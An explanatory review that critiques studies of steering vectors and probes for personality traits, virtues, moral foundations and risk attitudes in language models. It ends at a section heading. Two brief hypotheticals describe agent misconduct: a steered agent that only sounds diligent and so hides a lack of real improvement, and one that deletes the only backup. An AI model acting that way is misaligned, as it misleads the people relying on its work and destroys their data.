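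Questionnaire scores also shift when researchers reword the questions. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, therefore propose reading traits from activations. They prompt a model to show a trait and then to avoid it, and have a second model score both sets of answers. They then measure where the activations for a neutral prompt fall on the line between the activations for those two prompts. If the two sets of answers score 90 and 20, and the neutral activations lie halfway along the line, the model scores 55. This method gave steadier scores than questionnaires. But the ends of the line still depend on how both models interpret the trait's name, so a stable score could measure something other than the intended trait.

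### Five regressions on 406 characters

Frising and Balcells read the Big Five traits of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Elizabeth Bennet, from activations. Llama 3.3 70B first answered a 50-item questionnaire as each character and briefly explained each answer. The researchers used these explanations as a description of the character. They put the descriptions in prompts, asked ten unrelated questions, such as what the primary colours are, and recorded the activations. Because the scores came from Llama, a probe trained on this data recovers Llama's ratings of a character, which may differ from those of human readers.

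To reduce noise, Frising and Balcells averaged the activations of all characters with the same score on a trait, which left each regression with far fewer than 406 data points. Each trait has ten items scored from 1 to 5, so there are only 41 possible totals, from 10 to 50. Each regression therefore had at most 41 averaged points from which to fit 8,192 weights, one for each number in an activation of this model.

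With so many more weights than points, a regression can normally fit the scores perfectly whether or not the activations contain the trait. For example, suppose there are two points and three weights. If the activations are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1) and the scores are 10 and 50, then the weights (10, 50, 0) and (0, 45, 5) both reproduce the scores exactly, even though they point in different directions. Random scores would be just as easy to fit, so only a test on new material can show that the weights reflect a real relationship between activations and scores.

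The researchers tested the directions by prompting the model with adjectives that psychologists associate with high or low levels of each trait. The matching direction separated the two groups cleanly, best in the middle and late layers. This is good evidence that the directions capture something real, but weaker evidence that they capture five separate things, because most of the adjectives at the high end are compliments. A direction that only distinguished praise from criticism could separate "kind" from "cruel", "organised" from "careless" and "curious" from "dull". A stricter test would apply the agreeableness direction to the adjectives for conscientiousness, which it should separate poorly if the two traits have distinct directions.

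The five directions were also nearly perpendicular, which Frising and Balcells take as a sign of several distinct traits. But noise in the weights could produce the same result, since random directions in the space spanned by 406 characters' activations would typically have cosines of only about 0.05. Directions for the same trait agreed reasonably well across activations recorded at different places in the text, so the weights cannot be pure noise. Fitting the weights to 300 characters and predicting the scores of the other 106 would help show how much of each direction is signal.

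To test steering, the researchers showed the model five extraverted and five introverted statements and asked it to pick the five that suited it best. As they increased the strength of the extraversion vector, the model moved in steps from choosing all the introverted statements to choosing all the extraverted ones. Only half the statements came from the questionnaire used to derive the vector. Since every statement concerned extraversion, the test could not show whether the vector also changed agreeableness or openness.

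When the prompt also described an extraverted character, the vector had no observable effect at any strength. The researchers also read open-ended answers and saw that the vector made little difference. This may be partly because they added it only at the last token of the prompt, which could be enough to change an immediate choice but not to affect several paragraphs of text.

### Vectors with a common component

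In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) found overlapping trait directions instead. They built difference-of-means vectors from thousands of texts written to show a high or low level of each trait. Difference-of-means vectors can overlap even when regression weights do not, so the two studies can report different cosines even if their findings about the models are compatible.

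The table gives their cosines, with neuroticism reversed into emotional stability so that the desirable end of every trait points the same way.

| | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Extraversion | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Conscientiousness | | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Emotional stability | | | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Extraversion | | | | 0.68 |

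The five vectors share a large component. All ten pairwise cosines are positive, and each vector's cosine with the sum of the five is between 0.59 and 0.81, compared with 0.45 for five perpendicular vectors. On average, the part along the sum makes up about half of a vector's squared length, compared with a fifth for perpendicular vectors. The obvious candidate for the shared component is a generally attractive personality.

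The overlap between the vectors might reflect how these traits overlap in people. In 1997 John Digman found that people's Big Five scores fall into two groups, with agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability in one and extraversion and openness in the other. The vectors roughly follow this grouping, with an average cosine of 0.43 within the first group, 0.68 within the second and 0.32 between groups, though emotional stability is closer to openness than to conscientiousness. But the training texts may also portray conscientious speakers as calmer and nicer than conscientiousness requires, and the cosines are consistent with either explanation.

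Bhandari and colleagues describe personality as a low-dimensional space because three components account for 93% to 96% of the variation among the five trait vectors in four models. A high percentage is expected, though, because five vectors can vary in only four dimensions once their average is subtracted. Three components would account for 75% even if the traits were perpendicular.

When the researchers used their vectors to steer Llama-3-8B towards a trait, a judge rated its answers an average of 2.64 points higher for that trait, on a five-point scale, than when they steered it away. This average covers all five traits. But the judge scored each answer only for the intended trait, and other traits visibly changed too. Steered away from conscientiousness, the model answered a question about writing an essay by planning to copy from the internet and play video games. It also called essays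 stupid, predicted that it would fail and complained that its brain hurt. A psychologist would see neuroticism in that answer as well as low conscientiousness.

Bhandari and colleagues report that making all five vectors perpendicular caused a "substantial drop" in steering, but they give no figure. They instead separated only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. They think the traits rely on shared meanings, and that removing those meanings pushes the activations into regions the model does not normally use.

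A less favourable explanation is that cheerful, pleasant answers get higher marks for extraversion, openness and agreeableness alike. A vector with a large pleasant component would then score well on all three, and removing that component would lower the score for the intended trait even if it made the steering more selective. Comparing scores for the other four traits before and after the separation would show which explanation is right. Vectors can overlap and still control traits selectively, as the PERSONA vectors for nervousness and carelessness did.

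A developer who wants a character to be both kind and anxious, an ordinary combination in people, has a further problem. The directions for agreeableness and neuroticism have a cosine of −0.55, so they partly oppose each other. If a vector's effect depends on how far it moves the activation along a trait's direction, adding one unit of each vector moves the activation only 0.45 units along either direction. The developer would need about 2.2 units of both to get the full effect of each, and large amounts tend to damage the text.

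### A map of 385 traits

Extracting five trait vectors from a model cannot show whether it organises personality into five traits, because the researcher chose the number. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, started with hundreds of narrower traits. They used an online quiz in which more than three million volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". For every pair of scales, they calculated the correlation between the average ratings across 2,000 characters.

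They then built a vector for each scale in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. For the scale from "joyful" to "miserable", for example, they asked the model to respond to ten everyday situations as characters known for being one or the other. After a second model discarded responses that did not clearly show the intended end of the scale, 385 scales had enough good responses. Each vector was the difference of means between the two ends.

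For each of the 73,920 pairs of scales, Geng and colleagues compared how similarly people used the two scales with how similar the scales' vectors were in the model. The two measures had a correlation of 0.77, and none of 10,000 random shuffles of the scales produced a correlation close to that. Excluding pairs within groups of near-synonyms, which could inflate the match, lowered the correlation only to 0.71. Noise in the ratings explains almost none of the remaining mismatch, because two random halves of the volunteers agreed almost perfectly.

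Character names in the prompts contributed a good deal to the match, but a substantial match remained without them. To illustrate each end of a scale, the researchers named the characters whom the volunteers had rated highest or lowest on it. If the same characters came top for two traits, both sets of prompts contained the same names, which could make the vectors similar regardless of what the model associated with the traits. Geng and colleagues checked this with prompts that named only the trait. On the 220 scales where both methods worked, the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.64, and the shared variance from about 60% to 40%.

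The vectors also worked on text unrelated to these prompts. Using dialogue from 256 characters whose names they had not used, the researchers compared each character's position along the 385 vectors with the volunteers' ratings. The typical correlation was 0.33, and it was positive for 95% of characters. Qwen might have identified some speakers from famous lines and used information about them from its training. But Little John, Robin Hood's warm-hearted companion, scored as cold because his lines are blunt, a mistake that would have been less likely if Qwen had relied on identifying him.

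Two axes explained 59% of the variation among the vectors. The first accounted for 37% and ran from ignorant, lazy and vague to knowledgeable, diligent and precise. The second accounted for 22% and ran from cold, cruel and gloomy to warm, kind and cheerful. Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues had found a similar pair in 1968, when they asked people which personality words went together. Social psychologists now call the two dimensions competence and warmth.

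These percentages depend on the choice of scales. If the volunteers had contributed a hundred scales about tidiness, tidiness would have accounted for more of the variation. The first axis might also partly reflect writing style, because the researchers averaged activations over whole responses, and a character known for being precise and knowledgeable presumably writes more precisely than one known for being vague.

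### Five traits, two dimensions or a way of talking

The two axes are compatible with the Big Five. Geng and colleagues used principal component analysis, which always puts the broadest differences first, so a general contrast between capable and incapable people will come out ahead of narrower traits even if those traits exist. The first axis combines diligence, which belongs to conscientiousness, with depth, which is closer to openness. The second combines kindness, which belongs to agreeableness, with cheerfulness, which belongs to extraversion. Psychologists who extract five factors usually rotate them to separate such mixtures. In 2024 Joseph Suh and colleagues applied a related method to the probabilities that language models assign to personality adjectives, and recovered factors that resembled the Big Five.

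One of the figures might look like direct support for five traits. The "participation ratio" of the vectors, a measure of how many dimensions they effectively use, was 5.16. For shares of variation p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

which equals 5 for five equal dimensions. But the two largest shares nearly determine the result on their own, since 1 / (0.37² + 0.22²) is already about 5.4. The ratio would be close to 5 however the remaining 41% was divided among smaller dimensions. In fact it takes 21 components to reach 90% of the variation, so the vectors contain much more than two dimensions, but nothing in that total singles out five.

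A better test would remove both main axes from the human and model results, then check whether what remained still matched and whether it formed groups resembling the five traits. Geng and colleagues removed only the first axis from the vectors, and the correlation was still 0.61. The warmth axis remained and could explain much of that correlation.

The experiment's results best support a claim about how people talk about character. The volunteers rated fictional characters, and writers tend to make villains cold and heroes brave. The model learned from similar stories and from discussions of them, so it could closely match the volunteers on which traits go together even if real people combined them differently. Geng and colleagues interpret the match similarly, as evidence that the structure is latent in language.

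Psychologists have debated a similar possibility about human questionnaires. In 1980 Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade argued that when people rate others from memory, their ratings partly reflect which words are similar in meaning, rather than which behaviours occurred together. But Big Five traits are linked to life outcomes, so similarity in word meaning cannot fully explain them. There is no comparable evidence yet for the model's vectors. Geng and colleagues did not use their vectors to steer the model, and Han and colleagues found that self-reported traits predicted behaviour poorly.

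To separate how people describe personality from how they behave, researchers would need pairs of traits that people expect to go together but that rarely do in observed behaviour. If the model's vectors for such a pair were similar, they would reflect the stereotype. Steering could then test whether a "conscientiousness" vector makes an agent verify its work and finish its tasks or only makes it sound organised. Sounding organised may be all that a developer wants from a novelist's writing assistant, but in an agent that manages someone's accounts, it could hide a lack of any other improvement.

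## Virtues and moral foundations

Personality traits describe how people tend to behave, but virtues also judge that behaviour to be good. A researcher could find that bold people start pointless fights, but if the researcher reported the same of courageous people, many philosophers would reply that the study had measured something other than courage. A developer who wants a "courage" vector therefore has to decide what counts as courage before asking whether a model represents it.

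Moral foundations avoid this problem because they describe what people care about when they judge right and wrong, whether or not they judge well. Researchers have also studied them more directly inside language models than any other moral categories.

### Character strengths

Peterson and Seligman chose their six virtues by reading rather than by factor analysis, looking for qualities that recur in Confucianism, Buddhism, Christianity, Islam, Athenian philosophy and other traditions. The virtues are wisdom, courage, humanity, justice, temperance and transcendence. Courage, for example, covers four of the 24 strengths: bravery, persistence, honesty and zest. Their questionnaire has 240 items, ten for each strength.

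Strengths under the same heading often do not go together in people's answers, which suggests that the six headings do not match real divisions among people. Different analyses have found between one and five factors. In 2015 Robert McGrath proposed three: caring, inquisitiveness and self-control. Caring includes both kindness and fairness, which the original scheme puts under humanity and justice. The original scheme groups persistence with bravery under courage, but McGrath puts it with prudence and self-regulation under self-control and has no courage factor. In 2017 Vincent Ng and colleagues, including Seligman, also found a general factor, which they called dispositional positivity. It resembles the generally attractive personality that the Big Five vectors seemed to share.

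Peterson and Seligman thought a good person needed only one or two strengths from each group, so one person might reach transcendence through humour and another through spirituality. Transcendence therefore looks more like a formative category, which summarises several strengths, than a single cause of behaviour. A "transcendence" vector would average examples of humour with examples of spirituality.

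### Moral foundations

The usual list has five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (which covers purity and disgust). Haidt and colleagues also expect these to form two broader groups, with care and fairness protecting individuals and loyalty, authority and sanctity binding groups together. American conservatives give the binding foundations more weight than liberals do.

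In 2011 Jesse Graham, Haidt and others analysed more than 34,000 people's answers to a 30-item questionnaire and found that five factors fitted better than one or two. But in 2020 Iurino and Saucier tried a short version in 27 countries and found that the five-factor model did not generalise well. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues, including Haidt, published a new questionnaire that splits fairness into equality and proportionality, since people who want equal shares often disagree with people who want shares to match effort. They also found that the relations between foundations varied considerably between societies, and that no grouping held everywhere.

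Other researchers add liberty as a sixth foundation, so two lists of six foundations can differ. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that all moral judgements are based on perceived harm. On their account, someone who condemns flag-burning sees a victim in it, even if that victim is only the nation. The evidence from humans supports several related moral concerns, but does not settle how many there are or where the boundaries between them lie.

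### The unity of the virtues

Aristotle thought that nobody could fully have one virtue without having the others. His argument, applied to courage, goes roughly as follows:

1. A virtue leads someone to act well, and not merely in a characteristic style.
2. Acting well in danger means facing it for goals that are worth the risk. A firefighter who enters a burning house to save a child is courageous, but one who goes in for a hat is reckless.
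3. Judging what is worth a risk requires giving proper weight to everything at stake, including other people's needs, rights and promises.
4. Only someone who cares about those things in the right way will give them proper weight. Good judgement of this kind, which Aristotle called practical wisdom, therefore requires kindness, justice and honesty.

Aristotle held that full courage requires practical wisdom, and that practical wisdom requires the other virtues. He allowed that children and animals can have a "natural" courage without practical wisdom, but compared this to a strong body that moves without sight and falls heavily.

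To draw a conclusion about steering, we must also assume that adding a vector strengthens the same tendency in every situation. A developer adds the same numbers to the activations whether the model is reading about the child or the hat. If the model becomes bolder in both cases, the vector has produced recklessness as well as courage, and a separate "courage" direction was the wrong target.

That premise is doubtful, because later layers can respond differently to the same added vector. A vector might make the model give more weight to the child's life relative to the danger of the flames, so that it would go into the fire for the child but not for the hat. But this vector would change how the model weighs goals, which seems more like practical wisdom than courage.

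Aristotle's claim that the virtues occur together in a person leaves room for them to have different directions. Similarly, if every animal with a heart also has kidneys, they are still different organs, and a surgeon can damage one without touching the other. A model might therefore represent courage and justice separately, but if a developer strengthened courage alone, the result would no longer count as courage. Socrates, in Plato's *Protagoras*, defends the stronger view that the virtues are all one thing, a knowledge of good and bad, and only this view gives us a reason to expect a single direction.

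### Can the virtues come apart?

Most people think they have met someone brave but unkind. A defender of the unity of the virtues can say that such people have only the natural version of a virtue, but then hardly anyone is virtuous, including most of the people we normally call virtuous. One answer is that practical wisdom comes in degrees, so someone who judges danger well but other people's feelings badly might have a good deal of courage and little kindness.

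In 1978 Philippa Foot suggested that a murderer can have courage without it operating as a virtue, much as a poison does not act as a poison everywhere it occurs. Robert Adams argued in 2006 that courage is a strength of self-government, which can be admirable even in someone who serves a bad cause. If Adams is right, it makes sense to look for a courage vector. Such a vector would make a model stick to its judgement under threat, whether or not that judgement was good, so a developer would have to ensure good judgement by other means.

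As a compromise, Neera Badhwar proposed in 1996 that the virtues go together within one part of life, such as work or family, but not across all parts. A manager could be fair, honest and brave at the office and none of these at home. A developer who accepted this might look for a "good colleague" vector and a "good parent" vector rather than one for each virtue.

### The situationist doubt

Gilbert Harman and John Doris raised a different objection in the late 1990s. They argued that broad character traits explain much less of people's behaviour than we suppose, and that small features of the situation explain more. In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, trainee priests passed a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands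 of schoolchildren chances to lie, cheat and steal, and found that behaviour in one kind of test correlated at only about 0.23 with behaviour in another.

Doris concluded that people may have narrow traits, such as honesty in exams or courage in rough seas with friends, but seldom honesty or courage in general. Defenders of virtue ethics reply that Aristotle expected full virtue to be rare, so an experiment on ordinary people cannot refute him. Weak correlations between single tests can also hide a stable average. If single tests correlate at 0.23, the average of nine should correlate with the average of another nine at

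(9 × 0.23) / (1 + 8 × 0.23) ≈ 0.73

This rescues honesty as a description of someone's record, though a developer usually wants to know what an agent will do next.

A language model might have a broad honesty direction even if people are honest only in particular kinds of situations, because writers use "honest" as if it named one trait. The model's behaviour could still depend on the situation. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three models about the same moral scenario in three ways while keeping to one ethical outlook, such as virtue ethics. They translated the answers into formal logic and found contradictions in up to 78% of comparisons, depending on the outlook and scenario. Some versions slightly changed the moral tension, which might lead a wise adviser to change a verdict.

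### Vectors for five foundations

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) is the largest search for moral foundations in activations. It covers 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half trained only to predict text and half also trained to follow instructions. Yu, Yi and colleagues started from short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a play. They used a language model to expand the set to about 200 descriptions per foundation and had experts check the results. For each foundation, they built a difference-of-means vector, using breaches of ordinary social conventions as the contrast.

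They then measured how far Reddit posts lay along each vector. People had already labelled these posts by foundation, and the researchers had not used them to build the vectors. In all seven models trained only to predict text, every vector separated posts about its own foundation from the non-moral baseline. Yu and colleagues conclude that the foundations correspond to highly separable directions, and that this supports theories with several moral foundations over theories based on harm.

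However, the separation was weak. The median AUC across the seven models ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, and guessing would give 0.5. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the layer that worked best for each foundation and model. A model could also separate posts about betrayal from posts about disgusting food by topic, even if people condemned both because they saw harm in them.

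Telling one foundation from another was sometimes even harder. Loyalty and authority were only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations apart in all 14 models. If the scores follow bell curves, even a gap of 0.27 corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.58. Sanctity was usually far from the rest. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, contrary to the theory, which groups fairness with care. The pattern looks more like three clusters (care, sanctity, and a middle group of fairness, loyalty and authority) than five foundations.

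To test steering, the researchers added each vector to the activations and scored the model's answers to the new moral foundations questionnaire, averaging equality and proportionality into a single fairness score. The score for the targeted foundation rose roughly linearly with the size of the added vector in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the slope was 1.42, so the largest vector, a fifth of the usual length of an activation, raised the score by about 0.28 points on a five-point scale.

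The count of 68 successes out of 70 exaggerates this evidence. At small doses, almost any vector changes a model's scores in proportion to the dose, and a random vector has about an even chance of raising a given score. Yu and colleagues searched every layer for the steepest upward line that fitted well, so a random vector would often have counted as a success too, and they did not steer with random vectors for comparison. They also report only the score for the intended foundation, so readers can't tell whether the care vector also raised the loyalty score.

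A further experiment comes closer to testing selective control. The researchers built a vector pointing from authority towards care and measured its effect on a separate questionnaire about values. Care should go with concern for others, and authority with tradition and conformity. The changes had the predicted sign in 64 of 84 cases, but these cases are not all independent, because some of the six outcomes are averages of others. Self-described politics moved in the predicted direction in only 4 of 14 models.

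The vectors may also encode topic and tone. Yu and colleagues found narrower features that pointed in nearly the same direction as the authority vector in Llama, including one for polite, expert-sounding answers and another for job titles containing "assistant". An answer that sounds expert does not necessarily express the view that people should obey authority. Steering with the ten closest features usually worked better than steering with the whole vector.

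### A shared moral component

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) looked more closely at how such directions relate to each other. The study used three small open OLMo models and six foundations, including liberty. For each foundation, a language model wrote 40 moral sentences and paired each with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. The study then trained a separate probe for each foundation to tell the moral sentences from the neutral ones.

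Every probe reached 100% accuracy at some layer, though on only 16 test sentences. This shows that the models represent moral content, but the care probe was never tested on sentences about fairness. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped the activations for moral sentences without using the labels, the groups hardly matched the foundations, scoring at most 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

The probes' weights had an average cosine of about 0.26 with one another. Six non-moral probes, for properties such as tense, formality and sentiment, averaged only 0.013. The moral directions therefore seem to share something that other directions do not. For six vectors of equal length whose cosines are all about 0.26, that shared part accounts for roughly

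(1 + 5 × 0.26) / 6 ≈ 0.38

of their variation, compared with 0.17 for perpendicular vectors. It could be moral relevance, or it could be emotion, since betrayal and cruelty are upsetting to read about. Reblitz-Richardson did not run the experiment that would tell these apart. The size of the shared part also depends on how researchers build the vectors. In the Kantian and utilitarian steering vectors of Xu and Sun, for instance, it made up most of the squared length.

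The six moral foundations did not fall into the individual and binding groups that the theory predicts, but the test could not have confirmed those groups. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect result would occur by chance one time in ten. Care and sanctity often ended up in the same cluster. This may mean little, because they are less similar than the average pair at the three layers for which Reblitz-Richardson gives all the cosines.

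Another experiment, relevant to the unity of the virtues, used dilemmas that set two moral foundations against each other, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to end a dying patient's agony. If the model only combined care with authority, the direction for such dilemmas should lie mostly in the plane of those two directions. On average across layers, the two relevant foundations explained 9% of a dilemma's direction, and unrelated pairs explained 4%. The rest might represent the conflict itself, which would support the idea of practical wisdom, but some of it probably reflects the dilemmas' story-like style, which the other sentences lack.

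### One foundation, two datasets

Reblitz-Richardson rebuilt the six directions from 30 published descriptions of wrongdoing, five per foundation. This provided most of the numbers needed for a test like Campbell and Fiske's, with foundations as the traits and datasets as the methods. The table gives cosines for difference-of-means directions in the larger OLMo model.

| Comparison | Cosine |
|---|---|
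| Same foundation, different datasets | 0.07 to 0.21 |
| Different foundations, both from the generated sentences | 0.41 on average |
| Different foundations, both from the published descriptions | 0.62 on average |

The care direction from one dataset is less similar to the care direction from the other than to the loyalty or sanctity direction from its own. The directions therefore fail Campbell and Fiske's standards, because their similarity depends more on the dataset than on the foundation. The agreement between datasets is well above the 0.016 typical of random vectors in this model, and Reblitz-Richardson takes it as evidence that the directions are not artefacts of one dataset. But a general moral component could produce this agreement on its own. To rule that out, we would need to know whether the care direction from one dataset matches the other dataset's care direction better than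 its authority direction.

The comparison is also somewhat biased against finding agreement between datasets. Five descriptions per foundation give a noisy direction, which lowers agreement between datasets. Comparing all the descriptions with the same neutral texts raises similarity within a dataset. The cosines between datasets also come from a different layer. A fairer comparison would use a few hundred examples from each source and the same layer throughout.

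Wording is a likely cause of the mismatch, and there is more direct evidence that it affects moral probes. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes on six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using the ETHICS benchmark, which has separate questions for duty, consequences, virtue, justice and common sense. A probe trained on duty got 67% of the virtue questions right in Llama-3.3-70B, while one trained on common sense got 51% of the justice questions right, about the same as guessing. The researchers took this uneven transfer as a sign that models represent the frameworks separately.

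They then reworded the test questions without changing their meaning, and the probes' predictions correlated only weakly with their original predictions. They conclude that the probes partly learned surface features of the benchmark. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether the models preferred the answer labelled A or B, but did not improve their ethical accuracy.

Training each virtue's probe on its own set of texts can make virtues look separate when the model does not represent them separately. For example, a model might have one number each for approval, words about danger and words about sharing, but none for any particular virtue. If the examples of courage mention danger and the examples of justice mention sharing, the two vectors might be (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2). Their cosine is only 0.2, so a researcher could easily report two distinct virtues. A second dataset might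 describe courage as speaking up in meetings, with hardly any danger words, and give a "courage" vector that looks unrelated to the first. Researchers can guard against both mistakes by writing examples of every virtue in several styles, training on some styles and testing on the others.

### Evidence on the virtues themselves

Direct evidence about virtue directions is very limited. No published experiment appears to have built separate vectors for several virtues, such as courage, justice and temperance, and tested how each affects the others. Xu and colleagues' virtue probe was about 95% accurate in the Llama model at deciding whether a described behaviour fits a named trait. It could do this by detecting a general signal that a word fits a description, even if the model had no direction for courage.

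Honesty is the main exception. Bhattarai and Alhanai list honesty, harmlessness and refusal among the properties that earlier researchers have steered. Zou and colleagues' honesty direction, for example, concerned whether a model states what it represents as true, which is narrower than the virtue. An honest person also has to judge which truths are not the listener's business, and may need courage to tell the others.

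A study of behaviour shows how hard it is to keep the virtues apart even on paper. Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*, asked models from nine families to rank five responses to each of seven everyday dilemmas, such as a colleague's mistake in a report that managers have already praised. For each dilemma, they also drew up an order of the responses from most to least courageous, and did the same for justice, truthfulness, temperance and practical wisdom. They kept an order only if at least 95% of more than 100 people confirmed it, although people may agree more readily with an order they are shown than they would produce it themselves. A model's score for a virtue on one dilemma is

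50 × (1 + r)

where r is the rank correlation between the model's order and the virtue's. Practical wisdom had the highest average, at 90, and temperance the lowest, at 77.

The five scores are strongly related. Ranking the responses by courage gives the same order as ranking them by justice in four of the seven dilemmas, and the same order as ranking them by truthfulness in four. Someone who always ranked the responses by courage would score 100 for courage, 94 for justice, 94 for truthfulness, 70 for practical wisdom and 45 for temperance. Across the nine models, the published scores for courage and truthfulness correlate at 0.97, and those for courage and temperance at −0.78. Most of the profile therefore seems to describe a single choice between speaking up at once and holding back.

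The scoring also departs from the doctrine of the unity of the virtues by treating practical wisdom as one virtue among five. In one dilemma, someone suspects that a project has a serious problem but has incomplete evidence. Raising the alarm immediately and publicly ranks first for courage and fourth out of five for practical wisdom. Aristotle would have called that response rash, but a vector that made a model choose it more often would count as a success on the courage scale.

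A better test would use cases where boldness and courage call for different actions. In one task, an agent might discover an error in its own work just before a deadline. In another, it might have the chance to save time by deleting the only backup. A boldness vector should make the agent more likely to admit the error and to delete the backup, whereas a courage vector should affect only the admission.

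## Risk dispositions

Boldness should be easier to study than courage, because a researcher can watch someone accept or refuse a gamble without judging whether they should. Psychologists and economists have studied such choices for decades, but they still disagree about whether willingness to take risks is one disposition or several. If it is one, a vector built from choices about money might also make a model's medical advice more cautious; otherwise, a developer may need a separate vector for each disposition.

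### Five domains of risk

Early questionnaires combined answers about many parts of life into a single risk score, which predicted behaviour poorly. For *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, Weber, Blais and Betz (2002) wrote 101 descriptions of risky activities in five domains: financial, health and safety, recreational, ethical and social. Examples include co-signing a friend's car loan, bungee jumping and cheating in an exam. They asked 560 Ohio State University students how likely they were to do each activity and how risky it seemed, then kept the ten items in each domain that best matched the rest of that domain. The scale became known as DOSPERT. Blais and Weber (2006) produced a shorter version, with six items per domain, in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*.

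Factor analysis roughly supported the five domains, except that financial risk split into gambling and investing. In a later sample of 357 students, gambling scores correlated more strongly with ethical risk-taking (0.56) than with investing (0.33). Social risk-taking, such as openly disagreeing with people, was almost unrelated to the other domains, with correlations between −0.15 and 0.13.

In a follow-up with 116 students, Weber and colleagues classed a student as risk-averse in a domain if they scored more than one standard deviation below the average, and risk-seeking if they scored more than one above it. Nobody was risk-averse in all five domains, and only four students were risk-seeking in all five.

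These are strict criteria, since fewer than 20 people were risk-averse in any one domain. Only two people were risk-averse in one domain and risk-seeking in another, but given how many people fell into each class, we would expect about 33 if the domains were unrelated. Weber and colleagues had chosen the students to cover the full range of total scores, which probably exaggerates this consistency. Even so, the students' risk dispositions do not seem to be independent across the five domains.

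People can also take the same risk for different reasons. Weber and colleagues modelled a person's willingness to do something as

willingness = a × expected benefit + b × perceived risk + c

where b is negative for someone who dislikes risk. They estimated a, b and c separately for each student in each domain. In no domain did more than two students have a clearly positive b, so the bold students mostly seemed to see less danger or more benefit, rather than to enjoy danger. With only ten items per estimate, a taste for danger would have been hard to detect. People may also call an activity safe because they already want to do it.

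A steering vector could make a model take more risks by lowering its estimate of the danger, raising its estimate of the benefit, or reducing the weight it gives to danger. Only the third changes its attitude to risk. Similarly, if someone dives into a shallow river because they think it is deep, their mistake is about the depth, and they may be no more willing to take risks than other people.

### One factor running through the domains

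Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of risk-taking to about 1,500 adults. They found a general factor, which they called R by analogy with g, the general factor of intelligence. Their model also has specific factors, so each answer has two sources besides error:

answer = g × R + s × specific factor + error

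Here g and s are the answer's loadings on the two factors. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used to Capture Individual Differences* reuses these factors and lists seven specific ones, including health, financial, recreational and traffic risk-taking. It reports that R accounted for 61% of the explained variance, and that people's R scores correlated at 0.85 with their R scores six months later.

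The 61% is R's share of the variance the factors explain, not of all the variance between people. Suppose every item has a loading of 0.5 on R and 0.4 on its specific factor. R then explains 0.5² = 25% of the variance in each answer, the specific factor explains 0.4² = 16%, and 59% is unexplained. R's share of the explained part is 25/41, or 61%. Two financial items would correlate at 0.41, and a financial item and a health item at 0.25. A general factor can therefore account for most of what the measures share even when a person's boldness about money only weakly predicts their boldness about health.

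The raw correlations in Frey and colleagues' data were lower still, averaging 0.08 to 0.20 between measures of the same type and 0.03 to 0.13 between types, according to *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*. Ralph Hertwig, one of the researchers, said in a press release from Informationsdienst Wissenschaft that R was based on self-reports and on how often people took real risks, and that the laboratory tasks did not seem to measure risk preference across situations.

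Later studies disagree about how useful a general score is. *Beyond money* (2022) found that general risk attitudes explained more of the variation in gambles for real money than domain-specific attitudes did. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (2026) was less favourable about using a general score to predict how often people take risks in everyday life.

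### Questionnaires and gambling tasks

The 2002 study had already found only a weak correlation between questionnaire answers and choices in a gamble. The students played a card game for real money, drawing from either a safe pile or a risky one. Their choices correlated at 0.28 with their answers about financial risk and almost as strongly, at 0.24, with their answers about ethical risk.

In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people and divided the measures into three types. Reliability here means the share of the differences between people that is not random error.

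| Type of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation within the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | Are you generally willing to take risks? | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Frequency | How many drinks did you have last week? | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural | Choosing between lotteries | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Propensity and frequency measures were nearly as stable over time as the major personality traits, and the propensity measures were most stable in middle age. Behavioural measures were much less stable. Measures of different types correlated at about 0.1 or less.

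Noise cannot explain all of this disagreement. If a propensity measure and a behavioural measure captured exactly the same trait, their correlation should be about

√(0.61 × 0.25) ≈ 0.39

A correlation of 0.1 is about a quarter of that. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. A gambling task, for example, may depend partly on arithmetic, while how much someone drinks depends partly on their friends.

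A researcher can reduce noise in measurements of a language model's risk disposition by asking it thousands of questions, too many to ask a person. This doesn't ensure that the measurements are valid, because even perfectly reliable data on a model's lottery choices might do little to predict its advice on motorcycle helmets.

### A vector from 3,000 gambles

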